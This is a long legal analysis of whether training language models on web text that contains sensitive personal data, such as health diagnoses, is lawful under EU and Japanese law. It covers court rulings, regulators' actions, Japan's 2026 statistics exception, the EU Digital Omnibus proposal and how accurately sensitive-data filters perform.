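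The ruling is also provisional. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court examined the case only summarily and could not refer a question to the CJEU. It expressly left open whether it would ask about "activation" if the case goes to full proceedings. Valentino Halim, a lawyer, welcomed the result in an interview with heise online, but he found parts of the reasoning surprising and was unsure whether the CJEU would support it.

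### What delisting would mean for a model

Because Google's index has an entry for each page, the company can carry out a delisting request by hiding one link in searches for one name without affecting other results. A model's weights have no entry for Novak's diagnosis, so the developer has to find a substitute for delisting.

The developer could leave the post out of its next training dataset, which is fairly easy once Novak has pointed to it, but that would not change the existing weights. It could also block answers about her health, which is probably the closest match to delisting by Google. The people who sued over Google objected to what others saw when they searched for a name, and delisting leaves the page itself on the web. But a developer can block answers only on systems that it runs. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models for download and cannot add a filter to copies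 on other people's computers. Retraining the whole model without the post would work, but no court is likely to impose that cost for one sentence.

The Cologne judges acknowledged that a company can delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent, and that this seriously weakens a central right of the people concerned. They answered that Meta had promised at the hearing not to use such data in later rounds of training, and that the information would therefore gradually fade. Novak's request would then mainly affect future models.

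She would also have to know there was something to request. The people in the Google case could search their own names and see the offending links, but Novak cannot search a private training dataset. She can ask a chatbot about herself, but a model that declines a question may answer it when it is worded slightly differently. And if she never used Facebook, she would have no particular reason to look.

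Meta's procedures made this worse. Pesch, a law professor who studies AI and data protection, notes in the blog post *AI hot mess* that the company had no process for objecting to what appeared in other people's accounts. The judges knew of this gap and still made the protection of third parties under Article 9 depend on a request, which helps people who know they are in the dataset but almost no one else.

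The case for keeping the data is also weaker for language models than for search engines. When a search engine removes a link, a published page becomes harder to find, so the CJEU weighed each request against freedom of information. Few people need a language model to be trained on a bookkeeper's medical diagnosis. The developer also chooses its sources and can screen the text before training, so its "powers and capabilities" may require it to do more than wait for complaints. In Russmedia, decided just over six months after the Cologne ruling, the CJEU required an online marketplace to carry out advance checks.

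The analogy therefore supports a modest version of the lenient view better than it supports the version the Cologne judges adopted. Under the modest version, a developer has to screen sources and text in advance, delete any sensitive data it finds and act on requests, much as the PPC told OpenAI to do. The developer would be excused only for what reasonable screening misses. Whether that amount is small depends on how well filters work, and neither the PPC nor the Cologne court set a figure.

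### One fine, which a court annulled

Regulators' behaviour also seems to support the lenient view, because they have punished very little. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went furthest. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and twelve days later it suspended the ban on condition that OpenAI take a list of measures. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. When the Garante announced the fine that December, it said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

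The exact charges matter here. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's appeal, lists them as follows:

| Charge against OpenAI | GDPR provisions |
|---|---|
| Did not notify the Garante of a data breach on 20 March 2023 | Article 33 |
| Did not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began | Articles 5(2) and 6 |
| Gave people inadequate information in its privacy policy | Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 |
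| Had no system for checking users' ages | Articles 24 and 25(1) |
| Did not run the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023 | Article 83(5)(e) |

The charges against OpenAI did not include a violation of Article 9 of the GDPR. Even the charge about training was that OpenAI had failed to show it had settled on a legal basis in time, which is narrower than a finding that no legal basis could exist.

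On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the whole decision for a reason unrelated to training. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company whose processing crosses borders deals chiefly with the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that were complete by that February date. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the change occurs before the final decision.

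The judge ruled only on competence and did not examine OpenAI's other objections, so the ruling does not settle whether the training was lawful. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) nonetheless describes the annulment as overturning the substance of the decision. The Garante had already sent Ireland its files on infringements it considered ongoing, and other national authorities had sent theirs.

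Ireland's Data Protection Commission has preferred to negotiate. Meta told it in March 2024 about its plan to train on Europeans' posts, and postponed training that June after the Commission raised concerns. The Commission then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which the EDPB issued in December. Meta revised its plan. The Commission gathered comments from other authorities and made further recommendations, and Meta implemented measures that included de-identification and a right to object. The Commission did not prohibit the training, but asked Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the measures were effective and appropriate.

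The French and Belgian authorities accept legitimate interests as a basis for training under Article 6, but this leaves open whether training complies with Article 9.

The Cross-Border Data Forum counted the Italian decision as the only final one of its kind in Europe. As of March 2026, then, no EU authority had penalised a language model developer for breaching Article 9 in training, and the one closely related fine had been overturned. In Japan, the PPC's notice to OpenAI carried no penalty.

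### Whether tolerance makes training lawful

Defenders of the strict view reply that a regulator that leaves a company alone has not declared its conduct lawful. The Italian case failed on the question of which country should have brought it. The Irish authority chose to monitor, and two people who attended the Cologne hearing told Pesch that the authority did not plan to open proceedings on possible violations before October 2025. Authorities can hold back for many reasons, including caution about acting alone against a large company.

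The agreement between European institutions may also be weaker than it appears. The night before the hearing, the Irish authority published a one-page statement that, according to Pesch, cited no provision of the GDPR. Pesch's two witnesses recalled the judges saying they would probably have to agree with it, and the written judgment cites the Irish decision not to intervene as support.

Hamburg's commissioner had maintained that language models contain no personal data, but reportedly abandoned that position at the hearing and announced urgent proceedings against Meta. After the judgment, the commissioner dropped the plan for the sake of a consistent European approach. Hamburg was therefore relying on a court that had relied on the Irish authority, which had only decided to wait.

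Pesch's main legal objection is that the Cologne judges let Meta process special-category data on the basis of legitimate interests, although Article 9 has no such exception. The lenient view depends on *GC v CNIL* to fill that gap, but the CJEU has never applied the ruling to a company that copies pages to build a new product from them. Pesch also thinks the judges knew too little about the technology to call the risks small. They did not mention in their judgment that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model that other companies can build into their own systems.

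This reply is weaker in Japan, because the PPC, the regulator responsible for the APPI, wrote the duties to make reasonable efforts itself. A company that fulfilled those duties could reasonably object if the PPC later punished it for any sensitive data that remained. But guidance cannot amend a statute, and the PPC kept the words "do not acquire" at the top of its notice.

Even if the strict reading is correct, a developer that had filtered carefully could expect milder treatment than one that had not tried. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, an authority that sets a fine must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what the company did to limit the harm. That is a reason to take precautions, but a developer that receives a smaller fine has still breached the GDPR.

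The people affected also do not have to wait for a regulator. In the Cologne case, a consumer organisation sued while the Irish authority was still only monitoring Meta. If full proceedings lead to a reference to the CJEU and the court holds that the ban needs no activation, Meta's precautions could reduce a fine but would no longer make the training lawful.

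## The view that the law has to make an exception for AI

Some lawyers and politicians believe that the bans forbid training on web text that contains any sensitive fact, and that no filter can remove every such fact. A developer could then fully obey the bans only by giving up web text, so they conclude that the law has to change. They agree with Korff that the present bans cover data collected by accident, and with the Cologne judges that it would be wrong to halt the development of AI over sentences that no developer wanted. But they would rather have legislators write an exception than have judges derive one from a ruling about search engines. Japan enacted an exception in July 2026, and the EU is still negotiating one.

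The reforms are also weak evidence about the existing law. In a draft dated 1 October 2026, the PPC's secretariat describes the current Japanese rule as requiring consent for sensitive information unless a listed exception applies. Its diagram of what the new exception will permit includes acquiring such information by web scraping. The regulator would have had less reason to want the change if it considered all such scraping already lawful. But legislators sometimes pass a provision merely to settle a doubt, so neither reform proves that training was illegal before it.

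### What Japan counts as making statistics

Japan's exception is part of Act No. 56 of 2026, which amends the APPI. The cabinet approved the bill on 7 April, the Diet (Japan's parliament) passed it on 10 July, and the government promulgated it on 17 July. Lawyers at the Miyake firm point out in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI* (2026) that the bill created an exception for making statistics, which it defined broadly enough to include some AI development, without singling out generative AI.

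Under the new Article 2(13), a business makes statistics when it extracts information about the parts of a large body of information, classifies, compares or otherwise analyses it, and so produces information about the trends or properties of the whole. The result must not be information about an individual, and the PPC's rules must list the activity as unlikely to harm people's rights and interests.

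A count of cancer cases by region fits this definition easily. Whether a language model fits is harder to say. Pretraining does analyse a large body of text for patterns, and most of what a model learns about grammar or chemistry is not about any particular person. In *CNIL's Misunderstanding of "Statistical Purposes" under the GDPR* (2026), the Japanese researcher Hiromitsu Takagi goes further and argues that creating a machine-learning model should count as statistical processing in Europe too. The paper responds to France's CNIL, which holds that using statistical techniques is not enough, because a developer wants a model that can perform tasks, not aggregated data for its own sake.

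The GDPR's recitals contain a test close to Japan's. The result of statistical processing must be aggregate data rather than personal data, and nobody may use it to support decisions about a particular person. Takagi's argument therefore depends on whether a finished model is aggregate data. A language model might output Hana Novak's name followed by a diagnosis, which a table of averages cannot do.

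The lawyer Watanabe, whose guide to the Act covers each provision in turn, draws the line according to whether the output comes back to an individual. The guide sorts some kinds of AI work as follows:

| What the business does | Watanabe's assessment |
|---|---|
| Pretrains a model on general patterns in a large dataset | may qualify |
| Estimates one person's health risks and shows that person the result | needs careful examination |
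| Scores individual job applicants | generally does not qualify |
| Estimates a person's politics, medical history or creditworthiness | does not qualify, or carries a high risk |

Watanabe adds that the exception may not cover fine-tuning on particular people's preferences or behaviour, or entering personal data into a finished model to get answers about individuals. So a developer could rely on the exception for pretraining and still need consent at a later stage.

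The PPC states the central condition more strictly in its October draft. The exception covers only the creation of statistics and AI models from which the correspondence with specific individuals has been excluded (*haiseki sareta*), not AI training in general. Taken literally, this condition would rule out almost every chatbot on the market, because a general-purpose model can name a country's president and list the president's policies. The drafters presumably did not intend that, since they wanted to help AI developers. But the condition must rule out some models, and the clearest candidate is one that completes Novak's name and address with "HIV".

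### Collecting what is already public

The new Article 30-2 opens two routes. The first, in paragraph 1, lets a business acquire special care-required personal information without consent if the information is currently public and the business needs it for making statistics. Several conditions apply:

- The developer must publish its name and a description of the AI development or other work before it begins, and must keep the notice accurate for as long as it handles the data. The PPC wants these notices to be transparent and easy to search.
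- It may use the information solely for the work it has described. It cannot reuse the data for advertising, hiring or scoring individuals.
- It may not pass the information on, except to another business under the sharing route described below.
- It must keep the data secure and supervise its staff and contractors.
- It must take measures to prevent anyone from restoring the original data from the result.
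- It must delete data that it no longer needs.

This is a large change from the existing exception for public information, which does not cover the forum post because Novak's neighbour is not on its list of publishers. The new exception has no such list. Watanabe's examples of public information are mild, such as an illness that someone mentions in a public profile or a newspaper interview, but the guide's test is whether the information is public when it is acquired. A post on an open forum passes that test even if the neighbour had no right to publish it.

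Novak would get some protection in return. According to the PPC's draft, she could ask the developer to stop using her data or to erase it, and the developer would have to handle complaints. She could also find the developer's notice. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the PPC's secretariat wants companies to post the details on a public page that search engines can read. But a notice that a company collects public web pages to train a language model would not tell Novak that her name is on one of them. Much as under the Cologne ruling, her protection would depend on a request that she has little reason to make.

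### Sharing data that was never public

The second route, in Article 30-2(5), lets one business give personal data to another without consent if the recipient will use it only to make statistics. Article 31-3 extends this to information that does not identify anyone by itself, such as cookie identifiers and browsing histories. The data does not have to be public under this route. Ministers confirmed in the Diet that a hospital's medical histories could qualify even with names and addresses attached, and that the recipient could be a company, a public body or a sole trader.

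Both parties must publish who they are and what the recipient will make, and they must agree in writing that the transfer relies on this exception. The recipient cannot use the exception to pass the data to a third business. If the recipient is abroad, it needs arrangements that meet Japanese standards. A contractor hired only to store or process a client's data cannot use the data for training, because the new Article 30-3 limits contractors to the work they were hired for.

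The strongest opposition to the bill concerned this route. Members of the Centrist Reform Alliance, an opposition party, repeatedly asked the government to make hospitals remove names and addresses before sharing data. The minister in charge refused to make this a general rule. Removing a name from a database column is easy, but much medical data consists of free text and images, and the minister thought cleaning all of it would be too much work for hospitals.

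The government offered a narrower safeguard. The recipient must need the data, so a hospital breaks the law if it carelessly hands over names that are plainly unnecessary and easy to delete. The minister gave the example of following pancreatic cancer through a series of scans, which doesn't require the patient's name. The PPC's draft similarly bars a transfer when the data carry a high risk of harm, are unnecessary for the purpose and are not technically difficult to remove.

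Japan already has a special statute for medical data, under which only certified operators may handle patients' records for research and development. Critics also complained that the bill's new exception lets an uncertified company do so under the general law. The government replied that the two statutes have different purposes, and that a certification requirement would defeat the aim of making data easier to use. But the health ministry conceded to the Diet that sharing under the exception does not automatically release doctors from their duty of confidentiality, and that whether a disclosure is justified depends on all the circumstances.

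Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported opposition from expert witnesses at an upper-house hearing on 19 June, under the headline *「統計特例」に懸念の声* (2026). In July three opposition groups proposed removing special care-required information from the exception. The upper-house committee rejected their amendment and passed the government's text.

### A surcharge on misuse

To balance the new freedoms, the Act introduces the APPI's first surcharge, an administrative payment meant to take from a business what it gained by breaking the law. It applies to four kinds of conduct: certain improper uses of personal information, obtaining it by deception or other wrongful means, illegally sharing personal data without consent, and breaching the statistics exception. A developer that collected diagnoses to train a model and then sold them as a list would breach the statistics exception.

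The PPC can impose the surcharge only if the business failed to take reasonable care to prevent the conduct, the conduct affected more than 1,000 people, and the harm was more than minor. The amount is based on the money or other benefit that the business received, with increases for repeat offenders and reductions for businesses that report themselves. The surcharge is therefore much less severe than a GDPR fine, which can be large even if the company made no profit from the breach.

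Opposition members objected that the surcharge is too low and covers neither poor security nor the unlawful acquisition of sensitive information, according to Watanabe's report on the Diet debate, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (2026). The second gap creates an odd incentive for AI developers, because a company that publishes a notice, uses the exception and then breaks its terms may have to pay, while one that ignores the exception and collects sensitive pages without consent breaches Article 20(2), which the surcharge doesn't cover. The PPC could still issue a recommendation and then an order, and disobeying an order is an offence.

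The government defended the limits as a "small start" that it would review every three years. It also admitted that it would struggle to collect from a foreign company without assets in Japan. Katsuya Uga, a specialist in administrative and information law, was more positive in an interview with BUSINESS LAWYERS, *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026). Uga thought the reform tried to balance tightening and loosening the rules, and most valued its steps towards real enforcement. The old conditions for orders were so demanding that the PPC had issued only one emergency order in about twenty years.

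None of these changes affects developers yet. Some of the criminal penalties take effect on 17 January 2027. The government will choose when the statistics exception and the surcharge take effect, no later than 16 July 2028, and the surcharge will not apply to earlier conduct. Until then, Article 20(2) applies in its current form, including its list of permitted publishers, and the PPC's 2023 notice remains the best guide to what the regulator expects. Because the Japanese ban applies to acquiring data, an exception that begins in 2028 might not excuse a crawl that a developer ran in 2026.

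### Whether training removes the link to individuals

The Japanese exception is based on the assumption that training turns personal data into something impersonal. An expert witness disputed this before the Diet, arguing that training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) does not anonymise the data, and that personal data remain personal after a program uses them to adjust the model's weights. Someone may still recover the text from the model, or use a membership inference attack to test whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

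The government answered that the risk of re-identification was extremely low. To use the exception, a business must process the data until the result is no longer information about an individual. The government described this result as more general than the pseudonymised and anonymised data that Japanese law already recognises. The PPC's rules would require measures to prevent anyone from restoring personal information from the result, and anyone who did so would be obtaining that information wrongfully.

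This reply does not answer the objection. The government was describing what the law demands of a finished model, but the witness doubted that training produces such a model. If a model can recite Novak's diagnosis, it is not the kind of product the government had in mind, and the low risk of that kind of product is no evidence that her own risk is low. Researchers have already extracted personal details from language models. A ban on restoring data may discourage attackers, but a user might receive Novak's diagnosis by asking an ordinary question, without attacking the model.

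Two further answers from the government suggest it knew the condition would be hard to meet. It accepted that no general technique can prove that a model has completely lost a piece of personal information, and gave this as background to its decision not to require audits before release. It also said that a business that had taken the necessary and reasonable technical measures would not automatically breach the exception, or owe a surcharge, if some link to individuals remained. It gave rare combinations of characteristics, unstructured data and membership inference as examples of how this could happen.

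The second answer matters greatly to developers of language models, because their data are almost entirely unstructured. It turns a condition about the result into something closer to a duty of care. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this, because the definition in Article 2(13) excludes information about individuals and makes no allowance for effort.

The government repeatedly said it wanted rules and guidelines under which businesses remove or disguise sensitive information before sharing it or training on it. Watanabe's guide lists other techniques that could help at later stages, including differential privacy during training, filters on a model's answers and attempts to remove information from a trained model. Watanabe sees the approach as a continuation of the PPC's notice to OpenAI, and advises companies not to train on raw sensitive data even though the statute does not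 require them to clean it first.

The two houses attached resolutions to the bill with different aims. Such resolutions do not bind a court, but they guide the officials who write the detailed rules. The lower house asked the government to prevent re-identification and to make sure that nobody interprets "making statistics" so narrowly that the exception shrinks. The upper house dropped the warning about narrow interpretation and instead asked the government to take full account of the risk that AI models will identify particular people or infer sensitive facts about them, and to have the PPC supervise the use of sensitive data as a priority.

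The PPC now has to choose between these emphases. According to Rijo, its October draft puts each proposal to the commission as a question and gives no date for the rules. The secretariat reasons that statistics and models without a link to individuals are unlikely to harm anyone. That is sensible, but it doesn't cover the hard cases, which are models that keep the link for a few people out of millions. The usefulness of the exception depends on how the final rules treat those models.

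### The order of duties in the EU proposal

The European Commission took a different approach in its Digital Omnibus proposal, COM(2025) 837, which it published in November 2025. It would add an eleventh exception to the GDPR's list. The new Article 9(2)(k) would permit the processing of special-category data in the course of developing and operating an AI system or model, and a new Article 9(5) would attach three duties:

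1. The developer must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing special-category data.
2. If it nevertheless finds such data in its training, testing or validation sets, or in the model itself, it must remove them.
3. If removal would require disproportionate effort, it must promptly and effectively prevent the data from being used to produce outputs or reaching third parties.

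A developer may choose its sources carefully, filter what it collects, and still miss the post about Novak. No exception clearly covers storing that post today, but the proposal would provide one if the developer's measures were appropriate. Korff's argument that one sensitive item can taint a whole collection would then be much weaker.

Suppose next that Novak finds out and writes to the developer. The developer has now identified the data and must act. Deleting one line from the dataset takes little effort, but if the model has memorised the line, the developer may have to retrain it to be certain the line is gone. The proposal's recitals give re-engineering a model as an example of disproportionate effort, so the developer could probably leave the weights unchanged and block the answer.

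The third duty suits a company that runs its own chatbot. A company that publishes its weights, as Meta does with Llama, does not control how others run the model, and sharing a model that contains Novak's diagnosis may itself give a third party the data. Such a developer would have a strong reason to look for sensitive data before release, and might be unable to perform the duty at all afterward.

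Another weakness is that the second duty starts only when the developer identifies sensitive data, so a developer who searches less has less to remove. The first duty limits this, because a regulator could decide that a developer who barely looked had not taken appropriate measures. But the proposal does not specify how much a filter must catch. The PPC's notice to OpenAI had the same structure and did not specify this either.

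The Commission intended the exception for sensitive data that remain in a dataset incidentally. Under the recitals, it does not apply when a developer needs the sensitive data for its purpose, so a company that wants to build a medical model from patients' blogs would have to rely on one of the ten existing exceptions. The recitals also tie the exception to what developers can find and remove, much as the CJEU had tied a search engine's duties to its powers and capabilities. In effect, the Commission proposed to write into law for AI developers the treatment that the Cologne judges had given Meta, and to add a duty to filter in advance, which those judges had not imposed under Article 9.

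Even if the Article 9 ban were lifted, developers would still need a legal basis under Article 6. The proposal therefore included an Article 88c, which would confirm that they can rely on legitimate interests for AI.

EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave its final approval to changes in the AI Act in June 2026. The Act's exception for correcting bias, however, concerns sensitive data that a developer uses on purpose, so it does not cover a diagnosis that a crawler collected by accident.

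### Regulators, critics and the unfinished negotiations

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, accepted the general aim of the exception for sensitive data. But their Joint Opinion 2/2026, issued in February, asked for the text to limit the exception clearly to incidental and residual processing and to require safeguards throughout a model's life. This is a notable concession from the EDPB, whose earlier draft guidelines Korff had used to support the strict view, and it suggests the authorities accept that some sensitive data will get through.

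They were much more hostile to the Commission's proposal, in the same package, to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, thought this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". A narrower definition could have helped some developers more than any exception, because Article 9 does not apply to data that fall outside the GDPR.

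The member states' governments settled their position in the Council on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the present definition of personal data. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes their version of the sensitive-data exception as narrow. Training material may contain such data only as an incidental remnant, and a company may not collect them deliberately. A company that finds them must delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

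The wording on incidental and residual data matches what the EDPB and the Supervisor had asked for. If "technically impossible" describes the Council's fallback exactly, the fallback is stricter than the Commission's "disproportionate effort", because a company can always retrain a model if it is willing to pay.

However, part of the abandoned definition returned in a new article. Cornelißen reports that under this article, pseudonymised data (data with names replaced by codes, for example) do not count as personal for a recipient who cannot work out whom they describe. An AI company that bought coded medical records might then fall outside Article 9 without needing the new exception. The article would not help with web text, where Novak's name and address appear next to the diagnosis.

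Supporters present the package mainly as an economic measure. Ireland held the Council's presidency, and its foreign affairs and trade minister, Helen McEntee, promised to simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Her colleague Thomas Byrne expected lower compliance costs and more innovation. But White mentions an article by Lokke Moerel, a business lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, who thinks the Commission's original provisions on AI training create more problems than they solve.

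Privacy groups have directed most of their criticism at the provision on legitimate interests, which the Council renumbered Article 88bis. Schrems's group noyb called it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and argues that it would automatically put companies' commercial interests first, even when the data come from people who have never been their customers or from messages written decades ago. The Council's text refers to the right to object and to the general duty to take technical and organisational measures to comply with the GDPR, but noyb responds that both would apply even without the reference. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that other organisations criticise the provision as a blanket permission for AI training.

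In Cornelißen's milder reading of the same provision, a company that relies on legitimate interests must still weigh them against the interests of the people concerned, because that weighing is part of the legal basis. This reading offers some reassurance, but noyb worries that in practice courts and regulators may do little weighing once legislators have named AI training as a legitimate interest. The Cologne court found for Meta even without such a provision.

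Together, the two changes would affect someone in Novak's position in two ways. One would give the developer a legal basis for training on posts about her, and the other would excuse the presence of her diagnosis in them. She would keep a right to object and a right to have the diagnosis removed or blocked once the developer knew of it, but both rights depend on somebody noticing the post.

The exception is not yet law, and its wording may change again. Parliament has to adopt a position before the final talks between the institutions can begin. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that it had none on 25 October, and Cornelißen gives February 2027 as the expected date. Ströbele Romero described the camps in Parliament in early October as far apart. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, attributes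 an earlier pause in Parliament's work to disagreements within Parliament's largest group, the European People's Party.

Governments were divided over the Council's position. Cornelißen, citing netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany objected mainly to weak protection for trade secrets. However, noyb lists Germany among the supporters. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, predicted that the position would cause argument. As of December 2026, the existing Article 9 still governs all crawling and training that falls under the GDPR.

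### A test of the model or of the developer

Japan's exception requires the finished model to have lost its link to specific individuals. The EU's would instead require the developer to show that it tried to avoid sensitive data, removed what it found and contained what it could not remove.

The EU and Japan would treat a developer differently if a tester got its finished model to produce Novak's diagnosis. In the EU, the developer would have to remove or block the data, and it would keep its exception if it responded properly. In Japan, this would suggest that the model was never of the permitted kind, and the developer might have lacked an exception from the day it crawled the forum. Blocking the answer afterwards would be a weaker defence in Japan, because the link between Novak and the diagnosis would still exist in the weights.

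A developer can also plan for the European test more easily, because it can record its choice of sources, its filters and its response to each complaint as it works. But when it crawls the web, it cannot know which sentences a model will later be able to reproduce, and the Japanese government has conceded that nobody can prove afterwards that a model can no longer reproduce any of them.

The Japanese test, on the other hand, applies to the finished model, so a company may deliberately seek out medical records to train it. That is attractive to anyone building medical AI, and it is also why the Diet spent so much time on hospitals. The European exception would be unavailable to such a company from the start, however anonymous its model turned out to be.

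The contrast would be smaller if the PPC wrote the government's assurance about reasonable measures into its rules. A Japanese developer, like a European one, could then keep the exception even if some memorisation remained, and regulators in both places would have to decide which measures are good enough. For a company that trains on web text, the first such measure is to filter that text.

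## Can filters keep sensitive facts out of the training data?

A filter for special-category data has to find the neighbour's sentence about Hana Novak among billions of pages without removing harmless ones. Its recall is the share of such data that it catches, and its precision is the share of its catches that are correct. A filter that deleted every page would have perfect recall but almost no precision. Little is known about how many mentions of illnesses, beliefs and convictions filters miss in real web text.

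### From site lists to language models

The least demanding filter checks only a page's address. The developer lists sites, such as patient forums or databases of court records, and the crawler skips them. This keeps out a lot of sensitive text with almost no effort, but it also excludes everything else on those sites. It would not help Novak, whose neighbour wrote in a general local forum.

Pattern matching searches the text itself. A regular expression describes the shape of a string, such as some letters, an @ sign and a domain name for an email address. Some numbers, such as international bank account numbers (IBANs), must also satisfy an arithmetic rule, so a program can reject most random strings. Pattern matching is fast enough for trillions of words, but it is poorly suited to finding diagnoses because they have no fixed shape.

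Names don't follow a fixed pattern, so developers find them with named-entity recognition. A small model trained on labelled text marks the words that refer to people, places or organisations. It can recognise "Hana Novak" as a name without having it on a list. Microsoft's free tool Presidio combines named-entity recognition with pattern matching.

A developer can train a classifier to find sensitive facts. People or a stronger model label several thousand texts by whether they contain such facts, and the developer trains a small model to match the labels. The classifier then scores every new text, and the developer deletes those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision.

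The most capable filter is a large language model that is given the text and the legal definition and prompted to classify whether the text fits the definition. It can connect a name in the first paragraph with a "she" and an illness mentioned much later. Running such a model over a whole corpus is expensive, so developers mostly use it to label examples for a classifier or to check what a cheaper filter has flagged.

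### A person, a fact and the link between them

An email address is an identifier wherever it appears, but a filter should target a diagnosis only if the text also identifies the person who has it. The filter therefore has to link the diagnosis to the right person. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) faced this problem in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, when they built a detector for special care-required personal information. They had to instruct a language model to exclude people who had died, characters in novels, and people merely mentioned near the fact, such as the patient's doctor.

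They also counted only full names, so they would include the neighbour's post but miss "the bookkeeper at number 12 has HIV", even though everyone in the street would know who that was.

What else counts as sensitive depends on the law. A Japanese Cabinet Order adds several items to the list in the APPI, including disability, test results, medical treatment and criminal proceedings. But the guidelines that Minamoto and colleagues summarise exclude information that only suggests a sensitive fact, such as someone borrowing a book about religion. Under the CJEU's judgment in OT, information from which a reader can deduce a sensitive fact is also special-category data, so a filter that applied the Japanese definition perfectly would still miss much of what the European ban covers.

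Even professional annotators disagree about how sensitive a piece of data is. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators to check how sensitive 510 items were. They agreed on 90.5% of the items, but most items were easy, and their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.25 out of 1.

People also disagree about how to label ordinary identifiers. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled a public set of test sentences using detailed written definitions. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, they dropped well over half of the original positives. One of those dropped was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which had been labelled as containing a passport number. A filter's published recall therefore depends partly on whose labels the testers used.

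### How accurate the filters are

Minamoto and colleagues began with 2.61 million Japanese texts from Common Crawl. Name recognition found a person in 1.06 million of them, and two small language models then searched those for sensitive facts. One model flagged 72,262 texts, but only 11 of the 100 the researchers checked had been flagged correctly. The researchers kept the 2,373 texts that both models had flagged, with one model highly confident, and passed these to a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. After some manual correction, they had 1,216 texts. Medical histories (377) and disabilities (316) were the largest groups, and only six texts revealed someone's social status.

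They then trained faster classifiers on illness, disability and crime, the three largest categories of fact. On labelled texts held back from training, the best low-compute combination had 91% recall and 85% precision. ModernBERT, a slower classifier, scored above 95% on both.

The results on the open web were much worse. Two people checked samples of the texts containing names that each system flagged. Only 22–47% of the trained classifiers' flags were right, compared with about 70% for gpt-oss-120b. Most of the classifiers' false alarms were texts on sensitive topics, such as medical care or disability welfare, that revealed nothing about an identifiable person. The classifiers had learned to recognise these topics rather than disclosures about people. Targets are also far rarer on the web than in the training set, where they made up a tenth of the texts, and this alone lowers the share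 of flags that are right.

The researchers did not measure how many targets the classifiers missed on the web, which would have required reading a huge number of unflagged texts. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many were lost during labelling. If 11% of one small model's 72,262 flags were correct, that model alone found about 8,000 targets, while the finished set contained 1,216, or about 15% of that number. This percentage isn't a fair measure of the final classifiers, because the researchers wanted clean examples more than a complete list. But the classifiers learned only from the finished set, and the researchers warn that the classifiers cannot recognise kinds of disclosure that the language models overlooked.

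Recall is easier to measure on invented text, because the testers know every item a detector should find. REDACT contains 13,427 artificial records in 25 languages, and Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 of them. The most sensitive group in their test covers religion, health, ethnicity, sexual orientation, party and union membership, crime and dates of birth.

| Detector | How it works | Recall on the most sensitive group |
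|---|---|---|
| Presidio | patterns and name recognition | 7% |
| GLiNER | small model that searches for categories the user names | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | trained classifier | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | large language model | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | large language model | 77% |

The language models did best in all 25 languages, including Japanese, and newer models would probably do better still. But the artificial records often state a sensitive fact explicitly, as in "Religion: Catholic", which the researchers caution may have helped the language models. The Privacy Filter's 57% also makes it look better than it is, because much of it came from broad labels for identity and account numbers, and the filter still had difficulty with religion.

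Scores for ordinary personal data vary just as widely. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reports that the Privacy Filter is meant to help users find names and bank account numbers in text, including training data. OpenAI called it state of the art, and it had 98% recall and 94% precision on one public test, according to Ben, a blogger at the software company Grepture. On REDACT, it had an F1 score of 0.51, where a high F1 requires both high recall and high precision. Language may explain part of the gap, since a copy of the model's description at FriendliAI lists its language as "Primarily English".

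Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, also found low recall across languages. Name recognition caught 36% of the personal data in their test, a language model given no examples caught 44%, and their own hybrid system caught 61%. In Polish, name recognition caught only 20%.

### An audit of a dataset after cleaning

The most detailed evidence of what remains in a dataset after cleaning comes from DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. People have downloaded it or its smaller versions more than two million times. Its creators drew on Common Crawl, removed sexual and toxic material, and blurred the faces that a detection program found. They warned users that the dataset very probably still contained sensitive data.

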